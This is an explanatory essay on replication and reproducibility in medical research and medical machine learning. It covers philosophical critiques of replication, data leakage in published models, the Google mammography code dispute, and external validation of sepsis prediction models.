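The phrase "independent replication" can hide this problem. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, point out that a replication takes much of its design from the original, including the statistical model and the rule for deciding what counts as a result. Even if the two sets of patients are unrelated, the studies are independent only when their shared features are taken as given. The 97% in the first calculation depended on those features being sound.

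### Agreement between different methods

If the delay is the main worry, a third hospital could measure the proteins at the bedside within minutes of drawing the blood. Bedside devices have faults too, but there is no reason to expect them to exaggerate the same proteins. The table shows how far a positive second study raises the probability that the claim is true, which was 24% after Northside's study. A "separate flaw" is as common and serious as the delay but unrelated to it.

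| Second study | Probability that the claim is true if it is positive |
|---|---|
| Exact copy, with the same delay | 27% |
| Different method with a separate flaw and only 50% power | 37% |
| Different method with a separate flaw and 80% power | 48% |
| Different method with no such flaw and 80% power | 84% |

A less powerful study with an equally serious flaw would thus be better evidence than a perfect copy, as long as the two flaws had different causes. Goodman traced this idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who used the term "consilience" for cases in which several independent kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion. Such a conclusion may deserve more confidence than any one kind of evidence could justify. The principle also appears in Austin Bradford Hill's 1965 criteria for deciding whether one thing causes another.

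The advantage disappears if researchers can choose which agreements to report. John Ioannidis has warned that almost anything can be presented as converging evidence, because someone can always propose a biological link between two findings. Readers of a published success with a new method also can't tell how many other methods failed. Suppose a laboratory tests a claim that has a 64% probability of being true, using ten methods that share no flaw, and publishes only a success. A false claim now has a 40% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 5% for a single method, so the publication should raise the probability to 82% rather than 97%. Ioannidis prefers exact copies because they leave less room for this kind of selection.

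### Doubts about replication as a general standard

Several philosophers and statisticians have argued that science relies too much on replication as a mark of quality. Leonelli (2018), in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, distinguishes between kinds of research. Researchers running clinical trials control conditions tightly and rely heavily on statistics, so they can reasonably expect the same methods to give similar results. Researchers experimenting on mice have less control, and small differences in food, bedding or light can change the outcome. Many of them repeat an experiment to find out what makes the results vary, so a different result may be the most useful one.

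A doctor who describes a single unusual patient cannot repeat the observation. For Leonelli, the test is then whether any skilled observer in the same place would have noticed similar things. A scientist who uses up a rare stored tissue sample is in much the same position. She also fears that demanding identical results everywhere encourages researchers to write general protocols and leave out local details, such as the animals' bedding, that would explain why results differ. Her argument is strong for case reports and animal research, but it gives little reason to demand less replication of drug trials, where she herself says the strict standard fits.

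Feest (2019) makes a more general objection in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, though her subject is psychology. In her example, children do better on an intelligence test after listening to a fast piece by Mozart in a major key. An exact repeat can at most rule out chance. It cannot show whether the cause was Mozart, the speed or the key, so the researchers may have found a real effect but misidentified its cause. Playing a different piece by Mozart doesn't obviously solve the problem, because treating the two experiments as tests of one effect assumes that Mozart is what matters. Feest therefore prefers to call such work exploration. Similarly, in medicine, if two hospitals find that a drug helps patients with "sepsis" but define sepsis differently, it is unclear whether they have found the same effect.

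*Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication* replies that researchers always need some understanding of their subject, even to make an exact copy, and that the kinds of replication differ mainly in ambition. Partial knowledge is enough to start. In a study of music, for example, a team can try a fast piece by another composer without knowing the answer in advance, and the result will narrow the possibilities whether or not anyone calls it a replication.

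The philosopher Edouard Machery would drop the distinction between exact and conceptual replication. In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), he divides an experiment into its participants, treatments, measurements and setting. Researchers treat some of these as fixed and others as samples from a larger group, and a replication draws new samples of the latter. In the protein study, the patients are clearly a sample. Whether the handling of the blood is also a sample depends on the claim. If the claim is about protein levels in general, rather than levels in blood that has stood for two hours, a study that handles the blood differently is as much a replication as one with new patients.

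Machery's account helps researchers plan a repeat by requiring them to list what they want to generalise over. In his view, a replication tests only whether an experiment gives reliable results, not whether the researchers have interpreted them correctly. He and Feest therefore agree that resampling patients will never expose an error in the procedure, though only she values replication less because of this.

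Devezer and colleagues prove mathematically that a true result can have a replication rate arbitrarily close to zero, and a false result a rate arbitrarily close to 100%. Their proofs contradict an implication of some reformers' description of findings that don't replicate as "worse than fairy tales", namely that true results replicate. The rate depends on how the world works, but also on the model the researchers assume and the methods they use. In an extreme case, if a test made every result significant, its results would replicate perfectly.

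Their more realistic example concerns measurement error. In a simulation, the outcome rose by 20 units for each unit of the cause, but the analysis ignored random error in measuring the cause. With 100 observations, the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.9 to 12.4, far below the true value. The correct model gave an interval of 19.9 to 20.2. Diet questionnaires have the same weakness. If half the variance in people's recorded salt intake is random error, a standard analysis will find only about half of salt's true effect on blood pressure, and so will each repeat that uses the questionnaire. Recruiting more people makes the problem worse because it narrows the interval around the wrong value.

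Devezer and colleagues also describe a scientist who keeps adjusting her measurements to make her results more consistent. Her first estimate can be about 13 units from the truth, and her last can replicate almost perfectly but be about 15 units away. True results can fail to replicate when trials are small, and medicine has many small trials of treatments that work. If a trial has a 13% chance of detecting a real effect, which is the median that van Zwet and colleagues estimated for trials in the Cochrane database, 87% of identical repeats will miss it. The proofs by Devezer and colleagues show that false results can replicate and true ones can fail to, but not how often either happens. They refute the claim that replication equals truth, but they don't show that a typical replication is poor evidence.

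### The best case for replication

Sikorski and Andreoletti (2023), in *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, defend replication against most of these critics. They accept that it may make little sense in archaeology or for case reports. They argue that in experimental science every replication adds some evidence, and that critics are wrong to judge the practice by single attempts. If most of a long series of well-run repeats contradict a result, the result is either false or true only in conditions so narrow that it is of little use.

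Sikorski and Andreoletti also answer an objection from the philosopher John Norton, who pointed out that scientists had remained unconvinced by successful replications of a study on the healing power of prayer. They reply that no statistical experiment is perfectly reliable. Bayes' theorem shows why the scientists' reaction was reasonable even though the replications counted as evidence. Someone who gives the claim a chance of one in a million should raise it to only about one in 4,000 after two positive studies with the power and false-positive rate used above.

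They answer Feest that an overlooked factor could explain the result of any experiment, so her argument would count against experiments in general. This is only partly fair, because she objects to repeating the same oversight, which a better experiment can avoid. They are also too confident that repeats of acceptable quality will together converge on the truth. In the example of the delayed blood samples, the probability would never rise above 27%, even if every copy were run competently. For repeats to converge on the truth, the studies must have different weaknesses as well as being good.

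Failed replications are the strongest reason to keep replication central. Sikorski and Andreoletti call a failed replication a red flag that should prompt researchers to examine both the original study and the repeat. It is also pointless to ask whether an effect comes from Mozart or from the major key if there is no effect. Begley's team tried one experiment 50 times and it failed every time, so they had little reason to investigate the biology behind it. If chance is a serious possibility, an exact copy is the natural first step. If it succeeds, the next study should usually change whatever is most likely to have made the first two results misleading.

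### Whether the tests agree with each other

If rerunning, reanalysing and replicating all measured a claim's general soundness, claims that passed one test would tend to pass the others. Abatayo and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, using results from the SCORE programme. The three pairwise correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23.

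Even the highest of these correlations is modest. If half of all claims passed each test, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that claims that passed one test had a 65% chance of passing the other, compared with 35% for those that failed. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because the teams chose claims for robustness testing partly by whether a rerun had succeeded. The three measures correlated even more weakly with other possible signs of credibility, typically at 0.08, positive or negative.

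No field did consistently well. Education had the highest estimated replication rate, 63% (95% interval 32% to 86%), but the lowest reproducibility rate, 25%. Economics had the lowest estimated replication rate, 43% (95% interval 28% to 64%), but nearly the highest reproducibility rate, 70%. The replication estimates are too imprecise to rank the two fields.

The tests can still be useful when their results are only weakly correlated. A rerun can reveal a mislabelled column, while a new study can reveal that the original result came from a lucky sample, and there is no strong reason to expect both problems in the same papers. Chance also weakens the correlations, since a single replication sometimes misses a real effect. Abatayo and colleagues could not compare any of the tests with the truth, because there is no independent record of which claims are true.

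The figures do not apply directly to biomedicine. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE drew its claims from 3,900 social and behavioural papers published between 2009 and 2018. Health was one of a dozen fields, and the programme was not designed to represent laboratory biology or drug trials. Medical researchers should still hesitate to substitute one test for another, since the Oscar study had already shown that a nearly perfect rerun can leave a serious bias in place. Measuring the correlations in medicine would mean rerunning, reanalysing and replicating the same trials. That would be difficult because, as Naudet and colleagues found, researchers supply usable data for fewer than half of the trials published in journals that require data sharing.

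## Retraining a medical machine-learning model

Researchers can repeat a machine-learning study by rerunning the finished model or training a new one. If training with a different random seed produces a model with very different accuracy, the published accuracy probably depended partly on chance.

### Three tests for a medical model

Machine-learning researchers usually call a study reproducible if readers can obtain the exact published numbers. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, argued that this is only a small part of what medicine needs, and proposed three tests:

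- Technical replicability: do the same code and data give exactly the published results?
- Statistical replicability: does the claim survive resampling, such as a new random seed or a new division of the patients into training and test sets?
- Conceptual replicability: does the result hold under new conditions that fit the description of the claimed effect?

Northside's sepsis model would pass the technical test if an analyst retrained it and got an AUC of 0.80 again. It would pass the statistical test if the AUC stayed close to 0.80 across many random seeds and data splits. The conceptual test depends on what Northside claims. If it claims the model works for "patients at Northside", the model only has to work on later patients there. If the claim is about "hospital patients", the model has to work in other hospitals too.

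The three tests look like Goodman's three kinds of reproducibility, but they match only in part.

| Test | Nearest of Goodman's kinds | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Methods reproducibility | Goodman's term concerns the description of the work, while the technical test also requires the numbers to match |
| Statistical | None | Nobody studies new patients, so it cannot be results reproducibility |
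| Conceptual | Results reproducibility | Conditions may differ widely if the claim covers them, while Goodman's term requires closely matched procedures |

The statistical test is closer to a test of robustness. However, robustness concerns choices that experts can defend, such as how to define sepsis, and they have no reason to prefer one random seed to another. A result that depends on the seed is therefore harder to excuse than one that depends on a definition.

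None of the three tests corresponds to inferential reproducibility, because two hospitals could agree that a model passes all of them and still disagree about whether to use it. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) places Goodman's inferential reproducibility under "corroboration", meaning new evidence for a theory. The match is imperfect, because Goodman's definition also includes reanalyses of the original data.

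The names of the three tests have already changed, and the third test has had four. In *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021) renamed the first two technical and statistical "reproducibility", and called the third either conceptual reproducibility or replicability. *Image based prognosis in head and neck cancer using convolutional neural networks*, which used the scheme to assess three earlier cancer models, calls the third test "generalizability".

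### What other machine-learning researchers mean

Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers that described their subject as repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. They sorted the papers into eight topics:

| Topic | Main question | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection | Which of two or more models is better? | 19.8% |
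| Reproducibility | Can another team get the results with the original code and data? | 16.8% |
| Replicability | Can another team get them with different code or data? | 15.8% |
| Incentives | What motivates researchers to be rigorous? | 13.9% |
| Repeatability | Can the original authors get their own results again? | 12.9% |
| Maintainability | Does the system keep working as people, code and data change? | 12.9% |
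| Adaptability | Does the original code give similar results on different data? | 4.0% |
| Label and data quality | Do people label the data consistently and correctly? | 4.0% |

Fewer than half of the papers were mainly about repeating a study in any of the usual senses. Adaptability, which matters most to a hospital considering someone else's method, received very little attention, and Raff and colleagues call this one of the field's most glaring shortfalls. They define adaptability inconsistently, as the original authors applying the code to new data in one place and a different team doing so in another.

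Colliot and colleagues use the three tests for medical imaging, but rename the first "exact reproducibility" and add measurement reproducibility, the agreement between scans of the same patient. They also widen the statistical test to include a new sample of patients from the same population. If Northside tried its model on next year's patients, that could count as statistical reproducibility under their definition, although the National Academies would call it a replication because the data are new. Colliot and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and ask researchers to state what they varied. Without that statement, readers can't tell from the term "statistically reproducible" whether the team studied new patients.

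### Rebuilding the patient group

A reanalyst must first work out which patients the original team included. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried this with 28 published studies that predicted whether intensive-care patients would die. All the studies used MIMIC, a public database of more than 50,000 admissions to a Boston hospital, so the data were available, but only three studies had released their code.

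Johnson and colleagues used the published selection criteria to rebuild the patient groups from 38 experiments. In half of them, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the original. In the worst case, they found 21,969 patients, compared with 10,202 in the original study. They had already excluded two studies whose criteria were too complex to rebuild, so rebuilding the groups was somewhat harder than these results show.

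Seven of the rebuilt groups had exactly the right number of patients because four of the experiments used a ready-made set of 4,000 patients and the other three drew a random sample of a stated size. These matches therefore provide little evidence about the quality of the published descriptions.

A rebuilt patient group can be close to the original in size but have a very different death rate. Johnson and colleagues describe a 2009 study as one of the most faithfully rebuilt, with 10,696 patients against the original 10,066, and attribute the close match to the full description in a doctoral thesis. Yet 17% of the patients in the original group died, compared with about 6% in the rebuilt one. Either the two groups contained different patients or the two teams counted deaths differently. A reanalyst should therefore compare the number of outcomes as well as the number of patients.

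Much of the trouble came from rules that the original authors probably thought too obvious to mention. Several studies of death within a year reported far fewer deaths than Johnson and colleagues found, most likely because those studies excluded patients who died before leaving hospital. Other papers excluded patients with "missing data" without specifying which data. A rule such as "at least one heart-rate reading" leaves less room for error.

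Johnson and colleagues also trained two standard models on each rebuilt group, without tuning them. Logistic regression, a method that is decades old, did as well as or better than the best published model in 64% of cases. This suggests that the choice of patients and measurements can matter as much as the choice of algorithm, although papers tend to describe the algorithm in more detail. It doesn't prove that the newer methods were useless, because the patients were not the same as in the original studies and many of the original teams had aims other than predicting death.

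### Rerunning, reseeding and splitting again

Once the patient group matches, the technical and statistical tests for Northside's model would go as follows:

1. Retrain the model with the original code, split and seed. According to Colliot and colleagues, an exact match may also require the same software versions, the same type of graphics processor and the original rule for choosing among candidate models.
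2. Keep the split, change the seed and retrain, perhaps 20 times.
3. Draw 20 new splits and retrain on each. All of a patient's records must go to the same side, and the share of patients with sepsis should be about equal on both sides.
4. Within each split, use only the training patients for every step that learns from the data, such as filling in missing blood results or choosing the inputs.
5. Report the average and the spread for the seeds and for the splits separately, with a confidence interval based on the number of test patients.

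If the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.005 across the seeds and about 0.02 across the splits, the training process is stable, and most of the variation comes from which patients are in the test set.

The spread across repeated splits shows how stable the training procedure is, but researchers often misread it. With 400 splits, someone might divide a spread of 0.02 by √400 and report a standard error of 0.001. That standard error is false because every split reuses the same Northside patients, only about 600 of whom have sepsis. Colliot and colleagues warn that researchers can make it as small as they like by adding runs. To estimate the precision of one trained model, researchers need test patients who played no part in building it.

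### An exact match and a better model

Suppose one model classifies 172 of 200 test patients correctly (86%) and another classifies 166 correctly (83%). An analyst reruns the first model's code and gets exactly 86% again. The calculation was evidently sound, but the standard error is still √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The rough 95% interval runs from 81% to 91%, which includes the second model's 83%, so the exact match is little evidence about which model is better.

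Because both models were tested on the same 200 patients, researchers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the patients on whom their predictions differed. Suppose only the first model was right about 20 patients and only the second was right about 14. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −3 to 9 percentage points. At this rate of disagreement, researchers would need about 1,500 test patients for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

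The same two scores could also be stronger evidence. If the models had disagreed about only six patients and the first had been right about all six, the probability would be 3%. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the percentages alone, so a paper that compares two models should report how often each was right when the other was wrong.

A lucky seed can also produce a gap of this size. Suppose the first model averages 83.2% over 20 seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 runs is typically about 2.8 points above the average. A team that published only its best run would report 86%, and a rerun with the same seed would reproduce that figure. Retraining with other seeds would show that the model was no better than the second model.

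Such small gaps are common in the literature. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review of methodological failures, concludes that many new models offer improvements smaller than the evaluation error.

### How many papers allow the tests

In 2019, McDermott and colleagues also checked how many papers gave readers what they needed to reproduce the results. They compared health papers with papers on computer vision and on language processing, mostly from 2018. The 2021 article extended the survey to 511 papers from 2017 to 2019.

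| What the paper did | Health, 2019 survey | Vision | Language | Health, 2021 survey | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used public data | 51% | over 90% | over 90% | 55% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Released code | 13% | 37% | 50% | 21% | 39% | 48% |
| Reported variance | 38% | 17% | 33% | 44% | 21% | 32% |
| Used several data sets | 19% | 83% | 66% | 23% | 80% | 58% |

Health research was behind on everything except reporting variance, the spread of results over repeated runs or splits of the data. The figures are rough because one person read each paper in the 2019 survey, usually for between 45 seconds and three minutes, and missed any code that the paper didn't mention. The survey also checked only whether a test was possible or whether the authors had taken a precaution, not whether a result would pass, so a paper that reported its variance could still have a result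 that disappears with a new split.

*A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* cites the last health figure as 23% of papers using "multi-institutional" data, but the survey counted papers that used several data sets. Those data sets can all come from one hospital, and a single data set can cover hundreds of hospitals.

The surveys describe the field as it was at least seven years ago. In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) searched 2,610 papers from 2018 to 2024 for the names of well-known data sets and code repositories. They found that 74% of the papers used private data or shared no code. At three specialist conferences, 60% to 70% of papers used public data, compared with about 25% of the articles from PubMed, a database of mostly medical journals. Code sharing rose at the conferences but stayed below 20% in the PubMed articles.

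When Wu and colleagues read 30 of the papers themselves, they found that half used public data, although the automated search had detected only a third. The missed data sets probably matter little for the headline figure, because only 23% of the 30 papers shared code. At least 77% therefore lacked either code or public data. The conferences have improved somewhat since the early surveys, but most medical papers still don't provide enough for outsiders to attempt the technical test.

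### Data leakage

A model can pass that test even if its reported accuracy is far too high. One cause is data leakage, in which the model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. This has happened in research on premature birth.

A public database contains recordings of electrical activity in the womb from 300 pregnancies, of which 262 ended at term and 38 ended early. Many teams reported near-perfect predictions of preterm birth from these recordings. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, suspected that 11 of the studies had made the same mistake. Because the database had so few preterm births, the teams had added artificial preterm records, which a program generates from real ones. Balancing the two groups completely would take 224 artificial records. This technique is legitimate if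 the team first sets the test patients aside. If the team creates the artificial records first, some of those in the training set will be near-copies of real records in the test set, and others will end up in the test set themselves.

Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11 studies. One had reported an AUC of 0.99, and they also got 0.99 when they created the artificial records before splitting the data. When they split the data first, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Across the 11 methods, the corrected AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. They also tested both orders on random numbers that contained nothing to predict, and got an AUC of 0.95 with the faulty order and 0.48 with the correct one.

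They inferred the mistake because they could come close to the published figures only by making it themselves. They had to guess some missing details, but they chose the most favourable options, so poor guesses are unlikely to explain the fall from 0.99 to 0.54.

The same case shows why retraining may not reveal a leak. Vandewiele and colleagues averaged their results over ten different splits, and the faulty version still scored 0.99 because the artificial records were added before the data were split. Colliot and colleagues recommend new splits to detect leakage. This works if the reanalyst starts from the raw records and repeats every later step within each training set, but reshuffling the prepared table reproduces the leak each time.

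#### Inputs from the future

Some leakage comes from the input variables and remains however the data are split into training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it, so a doctor who knew that a patient took these drugs would not need the prediction.

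In the intensive-care study by Johnson and colleagues, one of the standard models used measurements from the first 24 hours to predict death in hospital. Its AUC was between 0.79 and 0.91, depending on the patient group. When they copied a study that used the entire stay, the AUC was 0.98. Measurements from a patient's last hours help to identify who died. Using them may be acceptable in a study that sorts past records, but it would be leakage in a model presented as an early warning. Whether an input leaks information therefore depends on when doctors would use the prediction, which an analyst can't learn from the code.

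#### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. Their 2023 article covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports that most of the fields are medical and suggests that medical researchers check one another's work more carefully because mistakes can do more harm. A Princeton student's thesis, *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* (2025), used language models to screen five million papers and doubled the number of papers known to be affected.

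These counts cover only known cases, so they don't give the share of all medical models affected by leakage. On the Princeton list, one review found problems in 16 of 62 radiology papers and another in 39 of 50, but reviewers may choose areas they already distrust. Kapoor and Narayanan also define leakage broadly. Their eight types include testing a model on an unrepresentative group, for example by leaving out borderline cases of autism. Earlier researchers did not call this leakage, and a narrower definition would give a lower count.

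Even famous papers can contain data leakage. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leak.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct, because a rerun can repeat a bug. Their concern is justified, but their definition uses one word for both whether a rerun can produce the same result and whether the analysis is correct. It is clearer to report separately that a model is computationally reproducible and that leakage inflates its accuracy, because readers then know what to fix.

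#### Why the score may not reveal a leak

Leakage often accompanies suspiciously high scores. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) found that studies with more severe leakage reported higher accuracy. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), the models with the highest scores on two sets of questions about tissue slides had been trained on more than 90% of the test cases. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of leakage because the studies also differ in other ways, such as task difficulty.

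Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, with a widely used collection of brain scans for training models to recognise tumours. They found that 28.8% of the official test images had a near-identical copy in the training set. They trained nine types of model with three random seeds each, then removed all the duplicated images from the test. Surprisingly, the average score fell by less than one percentage point.

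The small fall doesn't show that the collection is sound, because removing duplicates still leaves different images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Of the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who was also in the training set. The collection also merges several sources, some with many more tumours than others. A simple program given only properties of the image files, such as size and dimensions, could tell tumour from no tumour with 96% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The brain-scan models weren't given those properties, so this doesn't prove that they learned to recognise the source. But their scores can't rule it out, and using more seeds or a random split of the same images wouldn't settle whether they did.

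Splitting the data by patient would remove one of these problems. When cells from one patient are in both the training and test sets, a model can learn how that patient's slide was stained. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on leukaemia, suggests that splitting by image may partly explain why later studies reported near-perfect scores on a data set where the original competitors had done moderately well. Tools such as *bioLeak* (2026), an R package, check for patterns that may indicate leakage, but they can't show whether a doctor would have had a given input in time.

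### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

Reanalysts can look for such leaks only if they can see how the model was built. In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google and its partner institutions reported in *Nature* that their model read screening mammograms more accurately than the radiologists who had originally read them. On the American images, the model's false-alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. The team didn't release its training code, saying that the code depended on Google's internal tools and hardware. They argued that their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the model.

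That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and more than 20 colleagues, including John Ioannidis, objected in *Nature* that the description lacked details needed to rebuild the model, such as some of the training settings. They argued that without the code, other scientists could neither verify the result nor build on it. Wu and colleagues still cite the case as an example of how private data and code prevent outsiders from checking a model that its makers say outperforms experts.

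McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and published an addendum with more technical details. They agreed that transparency mattered but gave several reasons for not releasing everything. Legal liability for medical AI was unresolved, so unrestricted access could put patients, doctors and developers at risk. Companies also needed to earn a return on medical technology, as they do on drugs and devices. Finally, a trained model might reveal information about the patients whose records were used to train it.

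The privacy argument has some force. Colliot and colleagues also note that attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model, though protective methods exist. But the argument applies mainly to the trained model and the images, and much less to the training code, which normally contains no patient records. The commercial argument explains Google's decision but doesn't make the result easier to check.

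The critics were therefore right that outsiders could not carry out the technical test. The accuracy figures could still have been correct, and the authors had themselves trained a version only on British images and tested it on images from American women. Outsiders could have checked the model's accuracy without the training code if Google had let them run the finished model on their own images. Checking Google's data preparation for leaks would have required the code and, ideally, the images.

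### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for studies of prediction models, covers much of the information missing in these cases. It recommends that authors explain who was eligible and how they divided the data, handled missing values, and built and tuned the model. It also recommends that they report confidence intervals, any restrictions on the model's use, and enough detail about the finished model for others to make predictions for new patients.

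The guideline requires authors to state what data and code are available, but not to release either. They can comply even if they declare their code unavailable, as long as they give a reason. The guideline would have required Google to state clearly what it was withholding, but not to publish it.

Authors who use CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, report whether their training and test sets are separate by image, by patient or by institution. An honest answer would have exposed the shared patients in the brain-scan collection only if the authors knew about them. Many would not have, because the public copies came without patient identifiers, which Vangala and colleagues had to recover by matching images to an earlier release. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a more thorough form, the model info sheet, with 21 questions that require authors to argue that each type of leakage is absent.

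All these forms depend on what authors know and are willing to write. Wu and colleagues point out that authors can fill in a checklist wrongly, and that the conferences that required code went on to have much higher rates of sharing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify an info sheet unless the analysis can be rerun. Journals could therefore ask for code that starts from the raw records and a baseline that is given only information with no medical content, neither of which a checklist can replace. In the brain-scan study, such a baseline needed only minutes of computing time.

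## Testing a medical model on other patients

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. It is the usual way to test what McDermott and colleagues call conceptual replicability. Retraining a model on its own hospital's records can't show how well it will work elsewhere. An exact rerun of Northside's sepsis model at Northside gave an AUC of 0.80, but when the distant hospital tried the model on its own patients, the AUC was 0.68.

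*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may wrongly assume a "validated" model is approved for use, when many models that have gone through some form of validation perform poorly. Reviewers also don't always agree on what counts as validation. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* covers seven models for an abdominal infection in dialysis patients, and counts one as externally validated under a strict definition and three under a looser one.

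### What to settle before the test

The model's 0.68 at the distant hospital is a failure only if Northside had made a claim that the test could disprove. Before the test, the two hospitals therefore need to agree on which patients to include, which outcome to predict, when to make the prediction, how to measure performance and how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much a model's measured performance depends on the choice of patients. They ran version 2 of the Epic sepsis model on 198,494 visits and stays at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all the patients went home from the emergency department,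 and very few of those had sepsis. Ranking someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis is easier for a model than ranking two people who are both ill enough to be admitted.

The same scores also gave different results under three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 with the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, and 0.94 with one based on the rules for hospital quality reporting.

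The timing of a prediction matters because doctors order tests and treatments as soon as they suspect sepsis, and those orders appear in the record. Version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor results. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that version 1 could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. For version 2, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate test. A claim of "early warning" should therefore specify which event the warning precedes.

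The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and what happens, can be poor even when the ranking is good. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so surgeons could still use it to rank patients. At the start of the period, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so anyone who quoted the score to patients would have overstated their risk almost threefold on average.

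Researchers often judge whether a drop in performance is acceptable by a simple pass mark, such as an AUC above 0.7 or a new confidence interval that contains the original AUC. Van Calster and colleagues object that such rules lack a scientific basis. The second rule is also easier for small studies to pass, as it was with the repeated drug trial. If 3% of patients have sepsis and the new AUC is 0.70, Northside's model passes this rule in a test on 400 patients but fails it in one on 4,000, because the larger test gives a narrower interval. It makes more sense to base the pass mark on how the model will be used on the ward. A hospital might require it to catch at least 60% of sepsis cases with no more than six false alerts for every true one. The test should also be large enough to show whether the model meets the requirement. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule-of-thumb minimum of 100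 to 200 patients with the outcome.

### How often a warning is right

Testing a model on other patients can confirm one claim about it and refute another. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who trigger a warning, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't. If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two hospitals, but the condition is ten times as common in the first, a larger share of its warnings will be correct there. Testing the model in the second hospital would therefore confirm the sensitivity and specificity found in the first, but refute a claim that its warnings are correct equally often in both.

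| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital (20% have the condition) | Second hospital (2% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 160 | 16 |
| False warnings | 80 | 98 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 67% | 14% |

The model caught 80% of cases and cleared 90% of other patients in both hospitals, but its warnings were usually right only in the first. For warnings to be right 67% of the time in the second hospital as well, the model's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.2%.

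Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of patients with sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it raised no alert for 96% of patients without sepsis, compared with 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of alerts in Cleveland were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, because 1.8% of the Cleveland patients in the analysis had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. If sepsis had been as common in Cleveland as in Oregon, about half the Cleveland alerts would have been correct.

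That last calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 visits and stays at nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. A higher rate of sepsis by itself makes each alert more likely to be right, but hospitals with more sepsis may also have sicker patients, for whom the model can be less accurate.

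### One model or one recipe

"The model replicated" can mean that a finished model worked on new patients, or that a new model built with the same method on new data worked about as well as the original.

In the first case, Northside sends the distant hospital a trained model with fixed weights. In the second, it sends the code, the list of inputs and the training instructions, and the distant hospital trains a model on its own records. Suppose Northside's model gets an AUC of 0.68 there and the locally trained one gets 0.79. Routine records evidently contain enough information to predict sepsis in both places, but Northside's weights don't suit the other hospital's patients or practices. If the locally trained model also got 0.68, the training method would work less well there, perhaps because nurses take temperatures less often.

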